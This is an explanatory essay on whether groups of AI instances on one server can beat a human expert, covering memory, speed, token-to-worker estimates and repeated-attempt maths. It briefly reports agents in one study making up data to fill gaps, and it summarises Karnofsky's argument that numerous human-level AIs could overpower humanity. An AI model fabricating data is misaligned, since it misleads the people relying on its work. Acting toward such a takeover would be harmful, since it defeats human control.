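# Whether several cooperating AI instances on one machine can outperform one human expert, and what a threshold number of instances would mean

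## What an instance is, and three ways a group could beat one person

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. A company trains such a model once, at great cost, and can then run as many copies as its hardware can hold. In the last few years developers have begun to put several copies to work on one task, dividing the labour, comparing answers or checking one another's work. Could the copies that fit on a single machine (one server with its accelerator chips) do better than one skilled person? If so, would it mean anything to say that five copies, or fifty, equal an expert? People who argue about this often misunderstand one another because "copy", "better" and "person" each have more than one meaning.

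### Models, instances and agents

A model is a fixed object. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophy paper on which parts of an AI system might count as a mind, defines it as an architecture (the layout of the calculation) plus weights (the numbers learned in training). The paper distinguishes two things that people call an instance. A physical instance is a chip running the model at a given time. A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in one conversation, regardless of which hardware runs it.

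An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, able to work separately from other copies. This virtual unit is more useful for counting workers than the chip. One chip can serve many conversations at once, and a data centre can move a single conversation between servers from one message to the next, so the number of chips is a poor guide to the number of separate lines of work. The philosopher David Chalmers reaches a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he asks what a user is talking to and chooses a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory over both the hardware and the abstract model. How many instances a machine can run depends on its memory and speed.

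The context is the text an instance works from: its instructions, the user's messages, the files it has opened and everything it has written so far. Models handle text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. For each token it processes, an instance stores a set of numbers that it uses in later steps. This store grows as the instance works, while the weights stay the same. Two instances of one model therefore have the same skills and general knowledge, but differ in what they have read since they started.

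Instances also differ by chance. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the context and repeats the step. Suppose ten instances receive the same crash report. After the words "the fault is probably in the", the model might give "parser" a probability of 60% and "cache" 25%. About six of the ten will then open the parser's files and two or three will open the cache's, so their contexts will differ from that point. If the software always took the most likely token, ten copies with the same context would in principle write identical answers, and nine of them would add nothing. Differences in context can matter more than chance, since an instance that has read the error log has information that the other nine lack.

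Most research on groups of instances concerns agents, which Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines as language models that use tools in a loop. The instance writes a request, such as to search the web or run a test, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the instance continues from there. Small differences add up over many rounds, and Anthropic reports that its agents take different paths even from identical prompts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent that criticises and rewrites its own drafts as a single agent, because all the reasoning happens inside one loop.

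The instances in a group can also run different models. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) distinguishes homogeneous groups, which run one model, from heterogeneous groups, which run several. Anthropic's best-known result came from a heterogeneous group, in which a larger model directed instances of a smaller one. The group outperformed a single AI instance by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research questions, but the test did not compare it with a person.

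### Four ways to arrange a group

In the simplest arrangement, the instances work independently. Each attempts the whole task without seeing the others' work, and a checker (a test, a proof verifier, a person or another model) then picks a result. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives xAI's Grok 4 Heavy as an example of several instances all solving the same problem.

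Voting needs no checker, because the instances work separately and the group takes the most common answer. This suits a sum or a multiple-choice question but hardly suits a 500-line change to a program, since no two instances will write the same change. Kim and colleagues treat voting as a way of combining outputs rather than a separate category. In their experiments, an aggregator joined the outputs of the "independent" groups without comparing them. Those groups did not vote, so a poor score for them is not evidence against voting.

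A lead instance can instead split the task among subagents, instances that each handle one part, as in Anthropic's research product. The lead gives each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and the limits of its subtask. Each subagent then searches in its own context and sends back a condensed result. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the group found them by dividing up the question, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Subagents need clear instructions. Given a vague brief about the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

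Finally, peers can message one another directly. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* describes OpenAI's attempt in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages over 88 hours and produced a proof that still awaits formal acceptance. People chose the problems and redirected the effort once, but the agents within each group shared ideas without a human plan. One machine could hold far fewer agents, but the same arrangement works with three or four. Many systems combine arrangements. For example, the "hybrid" groups that Kim and colleagues tested had a lead instance and some messages between peers.

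### Three meanings of "outperform"

A group could beat a person by producing better work when neither has a time limit, by producing work of the same standard sooner, or by completing more work per day or per dollar. In practice, a group that beats a person in one of these ways can fall far short in another.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, gave 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design to 48 hired workers and to four agent set-ups. The agents' work was worse, and in places the agents had made up data to fill a gap. It also arrived 88.3% sooner and cost between 90.4% and 96.2% less. So did the agents outperform the workers? On speed and cost they did, by a wide margin, and on quality they lost. (These were single agents running models of 2024 and 2025. The gap in quality has probably narrowed since.)

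The same thing can happen when a group fixes a fault in a large program. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice. An engineer who knows the code spends a day on it, finds that two parts of the program both retry a failed payment, and removes one of the retries. Eight instances get the same report, and within an hour one of them has written a patch that checks for duplicate charges just before the money moves. The patch passes every test, and customers stop paying twice. The group has beaten the engineer on time but not on quality, because the double retry is still in the program and will cause some other trouble later.

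Cost is harder to judge. Eight instances use far more computation than one, and seven of the eight attempts were discarded, but the total may still come to less than a day of an engineer's pay. If somebody then spends the afternoon checking that the patch is safe, much of that saving disappears. If the shop instead has two hundred small, unrelated faults, each instance can take a different one, and the number of repairs per day rises almost in proportion to the number of instances, as long as somebody or something can check them.

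Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran into both situations in one project. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how, in early 2026, he set 16 instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The instances shared one body of code, and each claimed a task by writing a small text file so that no other instance would start on it. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each instance could pick a different one. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively one giant task. Every instance hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so the 16 instances did no better than one would have.

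The instances began making progress again after Carlini changed the problem. He used GCC, an established compiler, to build most of the kernel's files and left only a random portion to the new compiler, so that each instance could work on a different bug in different files. The model and the number of instances, sixteen, stayed the same, which suggests that a group's size alone is a poor measure of its ability.

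As with the shop's patch, the project's result depends on the measure. The group probably beat a human expert on cost but lost on quality. In two weeks, and for just under $20,000, it produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel. Carlini estimates that this was a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself, though nobody built a second one for comparison. He also rates the code as reasonable but nowhere near an expert's, and towards the end new features kept breaking old ones.

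When there is a deadline, a faster group can produce better work. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's published results for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, 100 agents were far ahead of groups of 10 and 30 after two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. The larger group therefore looks more capable if the test ends at two hours, but only faster if it ends later. A person is likewise a much stronger opponent with a week than with an afternoon.

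### Which person?

The phrase "a single human operator" could mean at least three things: a specialist working unaided, the same specialist with AI tools, or the person who supervises the instances, who may not be a specialist in the task.

A specialist with AI tools is harder to beat than one without them, because the specialist shares the group's easiest advantages. An instance can read a thousand pages quickly or draft a function in seconds, which may be enough to beat an unaided person. A specialist with access to the same model can use it for the same tasks, then accept, correct or discard the results. To win on quality, the group has to do something that the specialist and the model cannot do together. A specialist who uses the tools sensibly should never do worse work than without them, since ignoring them is always an option.

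The reasoning about speed is less secure. Wang and colleagues let their workers use any software they liked, and about a quarter of the human activities they studied involved AI. Workers became 24.3% more efficient when they fitted AI into their usual way of working, but 17.7% slower when they handed the work over to it, mostly because they spent time verifying and debugging. So AI tools make the human baseline stronger when the person knows what to delegate, though 48 freelancers are a small sample for judging how common that is. The agents in this study were also compared with a mixture of aided and unaided people, which is typical when nobody specifies the baseline in advance.

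It is odd to compare a group with its own supervisor, because the supervisor contributes to the group's performance. Carlini did not direct his 16 instances while they ran, but he spent most of his effort on the tests and environment that kept them on course, and those hours should count as part of the group's work. Julien Danjou, who runs a software company, writes in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck* that he has between five and twenty agents working for him on a busy day. Each finishes in a couple of minutes and needs a decision, and he has become the slowest part of his own company. If a result takes ten minutes to review, one person can approve 48 in an eight-hour day, no matter how many instances produced them.

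Sources disagree about whether groups will keep needing such a person. Surfing Complexity's *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (2026) predicts that human engineers will have to coordinate coding agents for the foreseeable future. One Useful Thing, whose author teaches managers and used to hold a similar view, now says that organising agents is no longer the hard part. A comparison with an expert need only state whether it tests the instances alone or the instances plus a person's day of work. Any threshold number, meaning the smallest number of instances that matches a given person on a given task, will depend on that choice.

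### The three views

There are three views on whether a small group can beat one expert. The first is that a few copies suffice once the model is good enough. The best-known related idea is the much larger "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which millions of copies work side by side. The second is that copies of a weaker model cannot match an expert, however many there are. The technology writer Ramez Naam defends something close to this in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, arguing that extra agents help a great deal with speed but much less with harder problems. The third is that the number of copies matters less than how they are organised and whether they have been trained to work together. Epoch AI holds a similar view and expects models that learn to coordinate to replace groups with hand-written roles.

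## How many instances one machine can run

All three views assume that extra copies need little extra memory. This is true once the first copy is running, because instances of one model share most of the memory they use. A single server can hold dozens or hundreds of instances, which is far fewer than a simple calculation suggests, and each one generates text more slowly as more are added.

### Why the second instance costs so little

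A server has to load a model's weights into its accelerator chips' own memory before it can run even one instance. This memory is very fast but in short supply, and a large model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes of it. Running a model never changes its weights, so every instance can read the same copy, and the weights take up the same amount of memory however many instances are running.

Each instance needs its own key-value cache, a store of numbers that grows as the instance works. To choose the next token, the model uses the tokens already in the context. For each of those, it computes a key, which helps it find the earlier tokens that are relevant now, and a value, which carries the information it takes from them. The server stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to process the whole context again for every new token.

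Suppose two instances are looking for the fault that makes the online shop charge customers twice. One has read the payment code and the other has read the error log, so their caches differ and the server must store both. But if both started from the same 20,000-token description of the shop's software, the server can compute the cache for that description once and use it for both instances. SGLang's *DeepSeek V4.1*, a guide to running that recent model with the open-source serving program SGLang, treats this reuse as essential for coding agents because their prompts repeat and grow from turn to turn.

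So the first instance needs room for the weights and a cache, while the second needs room only for a cache.

### The memory limit

The number of instances that fit in memory at once, n, is at most

n ≤ (M − W) / (k × L)

Here M is the total memory of the chips, W is the size of the weights, k is the number of bytes of cache per token, and L is the number of tokens in each instance's context. The top of the fraction is the memory left after loading the weights, and the bottom is the memory one instance uses.

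Outsiders can do this calculation only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. A current example is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2026. In the technical report, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company claims that the model matches the best closed models on standard agent tests, but concedes a gap on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. The report gives the size of the main cache as 890 bytes per token and the longest context as about a million tokens. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from another open-source serving project, gives the other two inputs, which are about 511 GB for the weights and 1,128 GB of memory for a server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips.

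Loading the weights leaves 617 GB of memory. A full context of 1,048,576 tokens takes 0.93 GB of cache, so about 660 instances would fit. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, each instance needs only 0.11 GB, and about 5,400 would fit. The first instance would need about 512 GB, including the weights, and each additional one less than 1 GB.

Real servers hold far fewer instances than calculated. When vLLM ran the model on four H200 chips, with part of the weights moved elsewhere, the cache had room for about 20 million tokens. An eight-chip server could run two such groups and hold about 40 million tokens. That is enough for 38 instances with full contexts or about 310 with 128,000-token contexts, around a seventeenth of the calculated numbers.

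Part of the gap is because each group of four chips loads its own copy of the weights, which leaves less room for caches. The rest is because the caches use more memory per token. Dividing the memory vLLM reports for them by the number of tokens gives about 8,300 bytes each, nine times DeepSeek's figure. The most likely explanation is that each of the four chips keeps its own copy of the cache, and that the software stores it less compactly than the model's design allows. The formula still holds, but k must be the number of bytes a token occupies across the whole server.

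The model's design matters even more than the software. In a post about the earlier DeepSeek V4, vLLM estimated that a model built like DeepSeek-V3.2 would need 83.9 GiB of cache for a single context of one million tokens (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). The table below applies that older design to the same 617 GB.

| Cache | Bytes per token | Instances with 128,000-token contexts | Instances with million-token contexts |
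|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2-style, calculated | about 86,000 | 56 | 6 |
| V4.1-Flash, calculated | 890 | about 5,400 | about 660 |
| V4.1-Flash, from vLLM's measured cache space | about 8,300 | about 310 | 38 |

On identical hardware, the limit is almost a hundred times higher in the second row than in the first. The V3.2 design was not wasteful by general standards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the models that came between the two, finds that their cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in one of the most common designs. Any statement about how many instances a server can run therefore needs to specify the model and the date.

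Some of the weights can also be stored off the chips. More than a third of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 511 GB is lookup tables, and the model reads only a few of their rows at each step, so they can be kept in the server's ordinary memory, which is slower but more plentiful. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026), a post from the organisation behind SGLang, reports that moving the tables there raised cache capacity by 36% on four GB300 chips (a newer NVIDIA type), at about the same writing speed.

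A server can also move caches out of the chips' memory. While an agent waits ten minutes for a set of tests, the server can copy the agent's cache to ordinary memory or to disk and bring it back later. DeepSeek keeps the main part of its users' caches this way for at least 72 hours. The formula limits only how many instances can be in the chips' memory at one moment, and a server may have many more agents than that partway through a task.

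### The speed limit

Even when several hundred instances fit in memory, they have to share the chips' time. To write one token for one instance, the chips must read the weights they need from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic that follows. If other instances are also waiting for their next token, the chips can read the weights once for all of them. This is called batching, and it's the second reason why extra instances need few additional resources.

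The saving is only partial, because each instance adds arithmetic and a cache to read. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of the model's parts (6 out of 384 at each layer, plus one that all tokens share). Two instances will often need different parts, so the machine has to read more of the weights for a larger batch.

The table shows the total speed at which NVIDIA's DGX Station, a desk machine with a single GB300 chip, wrote ordinary prose with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The totals come from vLLM, and the last column divides each one by the number of instances.

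| Instances writing at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| 2 | 124 | 62 |
| 4 | 168 | 42 |
| 8 | 302 | 38 |
| 12 | 378 | 32 |
| 16 | 416–423 | 26 |

Sixteen instances write about 4.6 times as much as one, and each runs at less than a third of the speed. If a job splits cleanly into sixteen equal parts, the group finishes it in a little over a fifth of the time. If the job is one long chain of reasoning, the other fifteen instances only get in the way, and the chain takes three and a half times as long as it would on an otherwise idle machine. (The weights don't fit in this machine's fast memory, so some of them sit in slower memory. An eight-chip server would be faster, and its speeds might fall off differently.)

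Operators have to choose where on this curve to run. SGLang offers one set of options for the fastest reply to a single user and another for the most tokens across many users. The first set uses a small add-on model to predict several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the predictions. This speeds up a lone instance, but the second set turns it off because the extra computation no longer saves time overall when the batch is large.

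Processing input also competes with generating output. Before an instance can respond to a file or a test result, the server must process that text and add it to the instance's cache, and the other instances may have to wait while it does. SGLang has a setting that runs more rounds of generation between batches of input processing. This interrupts the running instances less often but makes a new request wait longer for its first token.

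This matters more for agents than for chat, since agents read a lot and often write little. DeepSeek therefore designed V4.1-Flash so that most of the text an instance reads passes through only half of the model's layers, which should nearly halve the arithmetic. In practice, LMSYS found that a server with eight H200 chips processed batches of eight 8,000-token prompts 1.56 times as fast with this shortcut as without it.

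The settings that vLLM lists for agent work vary widely in how many instances run at once. On a pair of AMD's MI355X chips, it recommends a cap of eight running requests when 32 clients are connected, and the other 24 queue. On a pair of NVIDIA's B300 chips, the tested settings go up to 192 clients, with some of the cache held in ordinary memory. Scaled up to an eight-chip server, that range is roughly 30 to 770 instances at a time. vLLM doesn't list the speed of each instance at those settings, and at the upper end each is probably a good deal slower.

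Five or ten instances use a small fraction of a current server's capacity, and even fifty should fit if their contexts are moderately long. Estimates for a whole training cluster are far higher, but the claim that a small group could match an expert doesn't depend on them.

### Very fast hardware

Some hardware setups prioritize speed for each user. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips. It writes up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times as fast as the standard service. NVIDIA claims more than 150 tokens per second for each user with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger relative of V4.1-Flash, but on a rack of 72 chips rather than a single server.

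At 750 tokens per second, one instance writes faster than all sixteen on the DGX Station combined. It could make several attempts at a problem in sequence in the time the slower group takes to make them in parallel, and each attempt could draw on what went wrong in the last. Fast hardware therefore reduces the need for a group when writing is the slow part of a job, but it doesn't shorten a test suite that takes ten minutes to run. OpenAI's announcement doesn't state how many users the hardware serves at once, so it can't be used to work out how many such instances one machine could run.

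### Why tokens do not convert into workers

Dividing tokens per second by the speed of a person gives a rough estimate of the number of workers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* does this for an entire company, and its assumptions show why the answer is so uncertain.

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the autumn of 2025, produced in a day. It assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for running models, and that these chips achieved between 5% and 30% of their theoretical capacity. These assumptions give 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day, depending on how much arithmetic each token needs. A separate calculation, based on about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, gave around 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two into a median estimate of 19 trillion.

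It then estimated the number of tokens in a person's working day in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at about 380 words per minute, or some 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that number gives about 80 million workers. The second uses the number of tokens the model needs to do a person's work. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, which is equivalent to 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. This gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

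Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI also mentions an older method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by a guess at the brain's and gives only about 100,000. These figures all describe the same chips, and they differ mainly because nobody knows how much human work a token represents, an amount that changes from task to task. GPT-5 can translate a page using far fewer tokens than one would expect from a translator's thinking time, but on a difficult bug it may write hundreds of thousands of tokens to save an engineer one hour.

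The same trouble appears on one machine. Sixteen instances on the DGX Station write about 420 tokens per second, or 12 million in an eight-hour day. At 240,000 tokens a day per person, that is 50 workers. At the rates GPT-5 needed for software tasks, it is somewhere between 1.5 and 15. So sixteen instances could count as fifty people or as one and a half, before anyone has looked at the quality of a single answer. (Even this is generous, because it assumes that all sixteen write without a break. Agents spend much of the day reading and waiting.)

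Epoch AI's central estimate works out to about 15 workers per chip, or a little under 120 for an eight-chip server. A rougher calculation by the blogger caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, equates half an hour of one H100 with an hour of expert labour. By that estimate, the same server would do the work of 16 experts.

Both estimates count only tasks that models can already do. This restriction matters more than the arithmetic for whether a group can beat an expert, because if a model can't do a task however long it runs, no number of tokens equals an hour of an expert's work on it. Epoch AI acknowledges this limit and says its 7 million digital workers could not take over the jobs of 7 million people. Its estimate also leaves out how fast the models run. The 19 trillion tokens could come from a modest number of fast instances or a huge number of slow ones, and the two would suit very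 different jobs.

A figure for "human equivalents" measures the volume of work. If somebody has measured the tokens per repair, the figure can help estimate how many routine repairs a server might get through in a day, but it is not evidence that fifty instances would solve a problem that one instance can't.

### When the model runs somewhere else

When people say they are running twenty agents "on a laptop", the model is usually running on a provider's servers, which hold the weights and caches. The laptop holds the files, carries out the agents' commands and sends text to those servers over the internet.

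In this arrangement, the laptop's memory doesn't limit the number of instances. A million tokens of English text takes up a few megabytes on the laptop, while the server's cache for the same context takes up nearly a gigabyte, even by DeepSeek's own figure. The laptop may struggle if twenty agents run a large test suite or open a web browser at the same time, because that work happens locally. But its owner could move the tests to rented computers and start another hundred agents without adding memory to the laptop.

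The remaining limits are price and the capacity of the provider's servers. Some of the agents open on the laptop may be waiting for the server, and from the laptop they can look much the same as agents that are thinking hard. In one setup that vLLM describes, 128 clients connect to a server running on two NVIDIA chips. The server handles up to 96 requests at a time, while about 32 clients wait.

People can also run a model at home, where the memory limit applies in full. *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum about doing this, includes a log from the serving software that lists room for 4,093,302 tokens of cache and a maximum of 3.90 simultaneous requests of just over a million tokens each. The DGX Station has room for about 3.09 million tokens, which is enough for 24 instances with 128,000-token contexts but not quite enough for three with full contexts.

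## The case that a few copies are enough

A developer with one instance that works at an expert's level can run as many copies as its servers can hold, while an employer who finds one excellent engineer still has to find the second. People who think a few copies will be enough start from this difference, and some also argue that more copies can make up for what each one lacks in skill. The case for a few copies is strong when every instance already matches the expert. For weaker instances, it depends on whether the model ever finds the right answer and whether somebody can recognise it.

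### Copies of an expert

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the boldest version of the case in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He thinks people imagining human-level AI focus too much on how smart a single model will be and too little on the advantages copies have together. A firm could copy its best engineer, including that engineer's judgment and unwritten knowledge, or copy a whole team that has worked well and put it on a thousand projects. Because the firm can spread the high cost of training over all the copies, it can afford to give each one deeper expertise than any employee has.

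The copies could also pool what they learn. In the firm Patel imagines, a central AI sends out specialised copies and takes back their knowledge through written summaries, direct exchange of the model's internal numbers, or edits to the weights. He is describing AI that can do basically anything a person can, and he is only 25% sure the picture is roughly right.

Instances can pool their work through written summaries without any new technology. Lukas Finnveden's *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) explains that this is fast because a model writes one token at a time but can process the text it reads in parallel. An AI could therefore split into ten copies, follow ten lines of thought, read all ten results at once, and repeat. For the shop that charges customers twice, ten instances could each study one part of the program and write a 500-token note. Every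 instance could then read all ten notes in much less time than it took to write one, whereas ten engineers would need a meeting to share their findings. But the notes contain only what each instance chose to include. If the instance that read the payment code found a retry and judged it harmless, the retry may not appear in any note the other nine read.

Copies are also fast. With sixteen instances running on the DGX Station, each one writes 26 tokens per second, or nearly 1,200 words per minute, which is three times the speed Epoch AI assumed for human thought. An instance can also work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as an employee. If a token from the model were worth as much as a token of the expert's thought, the sixteen together would do about two hundred times as much thinking as one person. Dario Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by about 2027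 the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow software or the physical world may limit them.

The case for a few copies depends almost entirely on whether each instance is as good as the expert. If it is, a small group should win on speed and volume almost automatically. The group should also rarely lose on quality, because it can always hand in one instance's work and discard the rest.

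### Evidence from human groups

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists ways that working in groups helps people. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. Members of a group can specialise and teach one another. They can also spot mistakes in each other's suggestions, average their estimates so that random errors cancel, or choose the answer that sounds most credible, as a trivia team does.

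Some of these advantages transfer to copies better than others. Ten instances can take ten separate jobs. They can also check each other's work, but averaging their answers helps only when errors are random, and copies of one model tend to make the same errors. Specialisation is harder, because the copies start with identical skills.

AI Impacts also summarises seven experiments, and groups did better than individuals in most of them. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four solved logic and word puzzles much more often than individuals did. Nobody solved two of the puzzles, but even on those, the suggestions that groups rejected were mostly wrong, and the person who objected was usually not the one who had made the suggestion. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them. In 1952, Taylor and Faust had people play a version of twenty questions.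 Groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

These are mostly old experiments on short tasks, and they compare groups with individuals of similar ability. They make it likely that four experts will outperform one expert on many problems, but they don't test whether four beginners can outperform an expert.

### Copies on the training computers

The best-known estimates of how many copies there could be are for whole data centres. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity if there were enough of them. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The same amount of computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or several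 hundred million copies for one year. Karnofsky assumes that each copy can do anything a person can do working remotely by computer, so his argument doesn't require weak copies to match a strong one by working together.

*How large of an army could you make*, a forum post that repeats the exercise, assumes that a second of human-level thought takes 10¹⁷ operations, a thousand times Karnofsky's figure. It estimates roughly a million copies in 2050, each running at 100 times human speed. The speed matters as well as the number. A billion people with one second each could not solve a mathematics olympiad problem, according to the post, but one person with a billion seconds (about 31 years) should solve one easily.

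Finnveden's argument is more relevant to a small machine, because it allows each copy to be worse than an expert. Training a model on one token takes about three times as much computation as running it for one token, because training also works backwards through the model to adjust its weights. If a developer trains a model on D tokens in T seconds, the same chips can then run it at 3D/T tokens per second. Finnveden imagines a developer using a quarter of the world's AI chips, as of 2023, for a year. By the usual rule for matching data to model size, D would be about 220 trillion tokens. The chips could then process about 23 million tokens per second, enough for about 500,000 instances at 50 tokens per second each.

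*How large of an army could you make* assumes that 200,000 people work on AI, so the AIs would generate more than a hundred tokens per second for each of them. The AIs could therefore contribute more to research than all the humans even if the average token were worth far less than a second of a researcher's thought. Finnveden expects the AIs to make up the difference by thinking for longer, splitting work into smaller pieces, and generating many possible solutions and choosing among them.

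The same reasoning seems even stronger when the group has to outperform only one person. Sixteen instances on the DGX Station together produce 420 tokens per second, so to match the expert, each token would need to be worth only 1/420 of a second of the expert's thought, which seems very easy to achieve.

But this assumes, as Finnveden says in a footnote, that a large amount of poor thinking can be exchanged for a small amount of good thinking. If numbers and speed can't replace intelligence, he writes, humans could go on doing most AI research until the models finally "get it", and then the models would take over by a huge margin. We can't tell from token counts whether numbers and speed can replace intelligence. But for one of his methods, generating many solutions and choosing among them, we can calculate how many copies a group would need.

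### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose each instance has a probability p of solving a problem. It fails with probability 1 − p. If n instances try independently, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a perfect checker, which always recognises a correct answer and never accepts a wrong one, this is also the group's success rate.

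If one instance succeeds 20% of the time and an expert succeeds 80% of the time, eight instances are enough to outperform the expert. Seven attempts give the group a 79% chance of success, and eight give it 83%. In general, if p is the instance's success rate and q is the expert's, the group needs more than ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p) attempts.

| Success rate of one instance | Attempts needed to pass an expert who succeeds 80% of the time | Attempts needed to pass an expert who succeeds 95% of the time |
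|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 20% | 8 | 14 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 |

An eight-chip server with room for about 310 instances could exceed the expert's 80% success rate in one round even if each instance succeeded only about once in 200 tries. This is the best mathematical support for the view that copies can replace skill. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because only the group gets more than one attempt. An expert with two independent attempts and the same checker would succeed 96% of the time, and the group would then need fifteen instances.

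An imperfect checker changes the result much more. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the group hands in the first answer that passes. However many instances there are, the group's success rate cannot rise above

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p at 20% and f at 10%, the group's success rate cannot exceed 71%, so even a million instances would do worse than an expert who succeeds 80% of the time. To beat the expert, the group needs a checker that accepts fewer than about 6% of wrong answers. If each instance succeeds only 1% of the time, the checker can accept no more than about 0.25% of wrong answers. Weaker instances therefore need a better checker as well as more attempts, and adding instances doesn't improve the checker.

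### Measuring repeated attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made one of the early systematic measurements of this effect. They gave the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct the 300 real bugs in SWE-bench Lite, which come from public software projects. Each attempt was a full session in which the model searched and edited the code, and the projects' own tests checked the result.

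The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt, 29.62% with five and 56% with 250. The best system then available fixed 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts beat single attempts by GPT-4o (24%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26.7%) in the same software framework. The five attempts cost $10.80 for the whole set, compared with $39 for GPT-4o and $51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So a few copies of a weaker model beat one copy of a stronger one, at least where tests could identify a correct fix.

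The gain was still much smaller than the formula predicts. At 15.9% per attempt, the formula gives 58% after five attempts and practically 100% after 250. But it assumes the same chance on every fault, and the model's chance varied. If an instance fixes two of ten faults 80% of the time and never fixes the other eight, its average is 16%, but no number of copies will fix more than two. The real set was less extreme, and more attempts kept producing new fixes, but slowly. Four extra attempts added about 14 percentage points, and the next 245 added only 26. The threshold number may therefore be two for some faults and not exist for others.

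Brown and colleagues also tested what happens without a reliable checker. They had the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempt mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried to choose an answer by voting, by using another model to score the attempts, and by combining the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Although the copies had found a correct answer to almost every problem, these methods chose one for fewer than half.

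Tests are also imperfect checks. For 11.3% of the software faults, the tests could give different results on the same fix. Work that passes every test can still be poor, as the online shop's patch was.

The experiment had no human participants. All the faults had known fixes, so people had presumably solved every one of them, with no common time limit. That is a demanding baseline, and 56% is well below it.

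The 2024 percentages are out of date, and a higher single-attempt success rate would make the view more plausible. If p rises from 20% to 50%, the number of instances needed to pass the 80% expert falls from eight to three. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. For those tasks p may still be close to zero, in which case adding copies would help little.

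### Fifty instances for one salary

Most published estimates are for hundreds of thousands of copies or more. In one online exchange, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a leading model, a participant imagined managing 50 copies of it to do AI research, a group that might fit on one machine. Each copy would write 70 tokens per second, but only a quarter of the time, because it would otherwise be waiting for experiments. At $15 per million tokens, the group would cost about $400,000 a year, roughly what an AI company might pay a researcher.

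On average, twelve or thirteen of these copies would be writing at any moment. The DGX Station can run twelve instances at once, though at less than half the assumed speed.

Another participant objected that researchers also need chips for their experiments. If the manager spent a further $400,000 on those, each copy would have $8,000 a year, enough to rent about one H100 for the hours the copy spent waiting. The participant asked whether fifty unreliable researchers with one chip each would discover more than a few top researchers with tens of thousands. The first participant replied that a company would probably spend at least five times as much on experiments as on running the copies. Giving one researcher constant use of 2,000 chips costs about $35 million a year, far more than $400,000.

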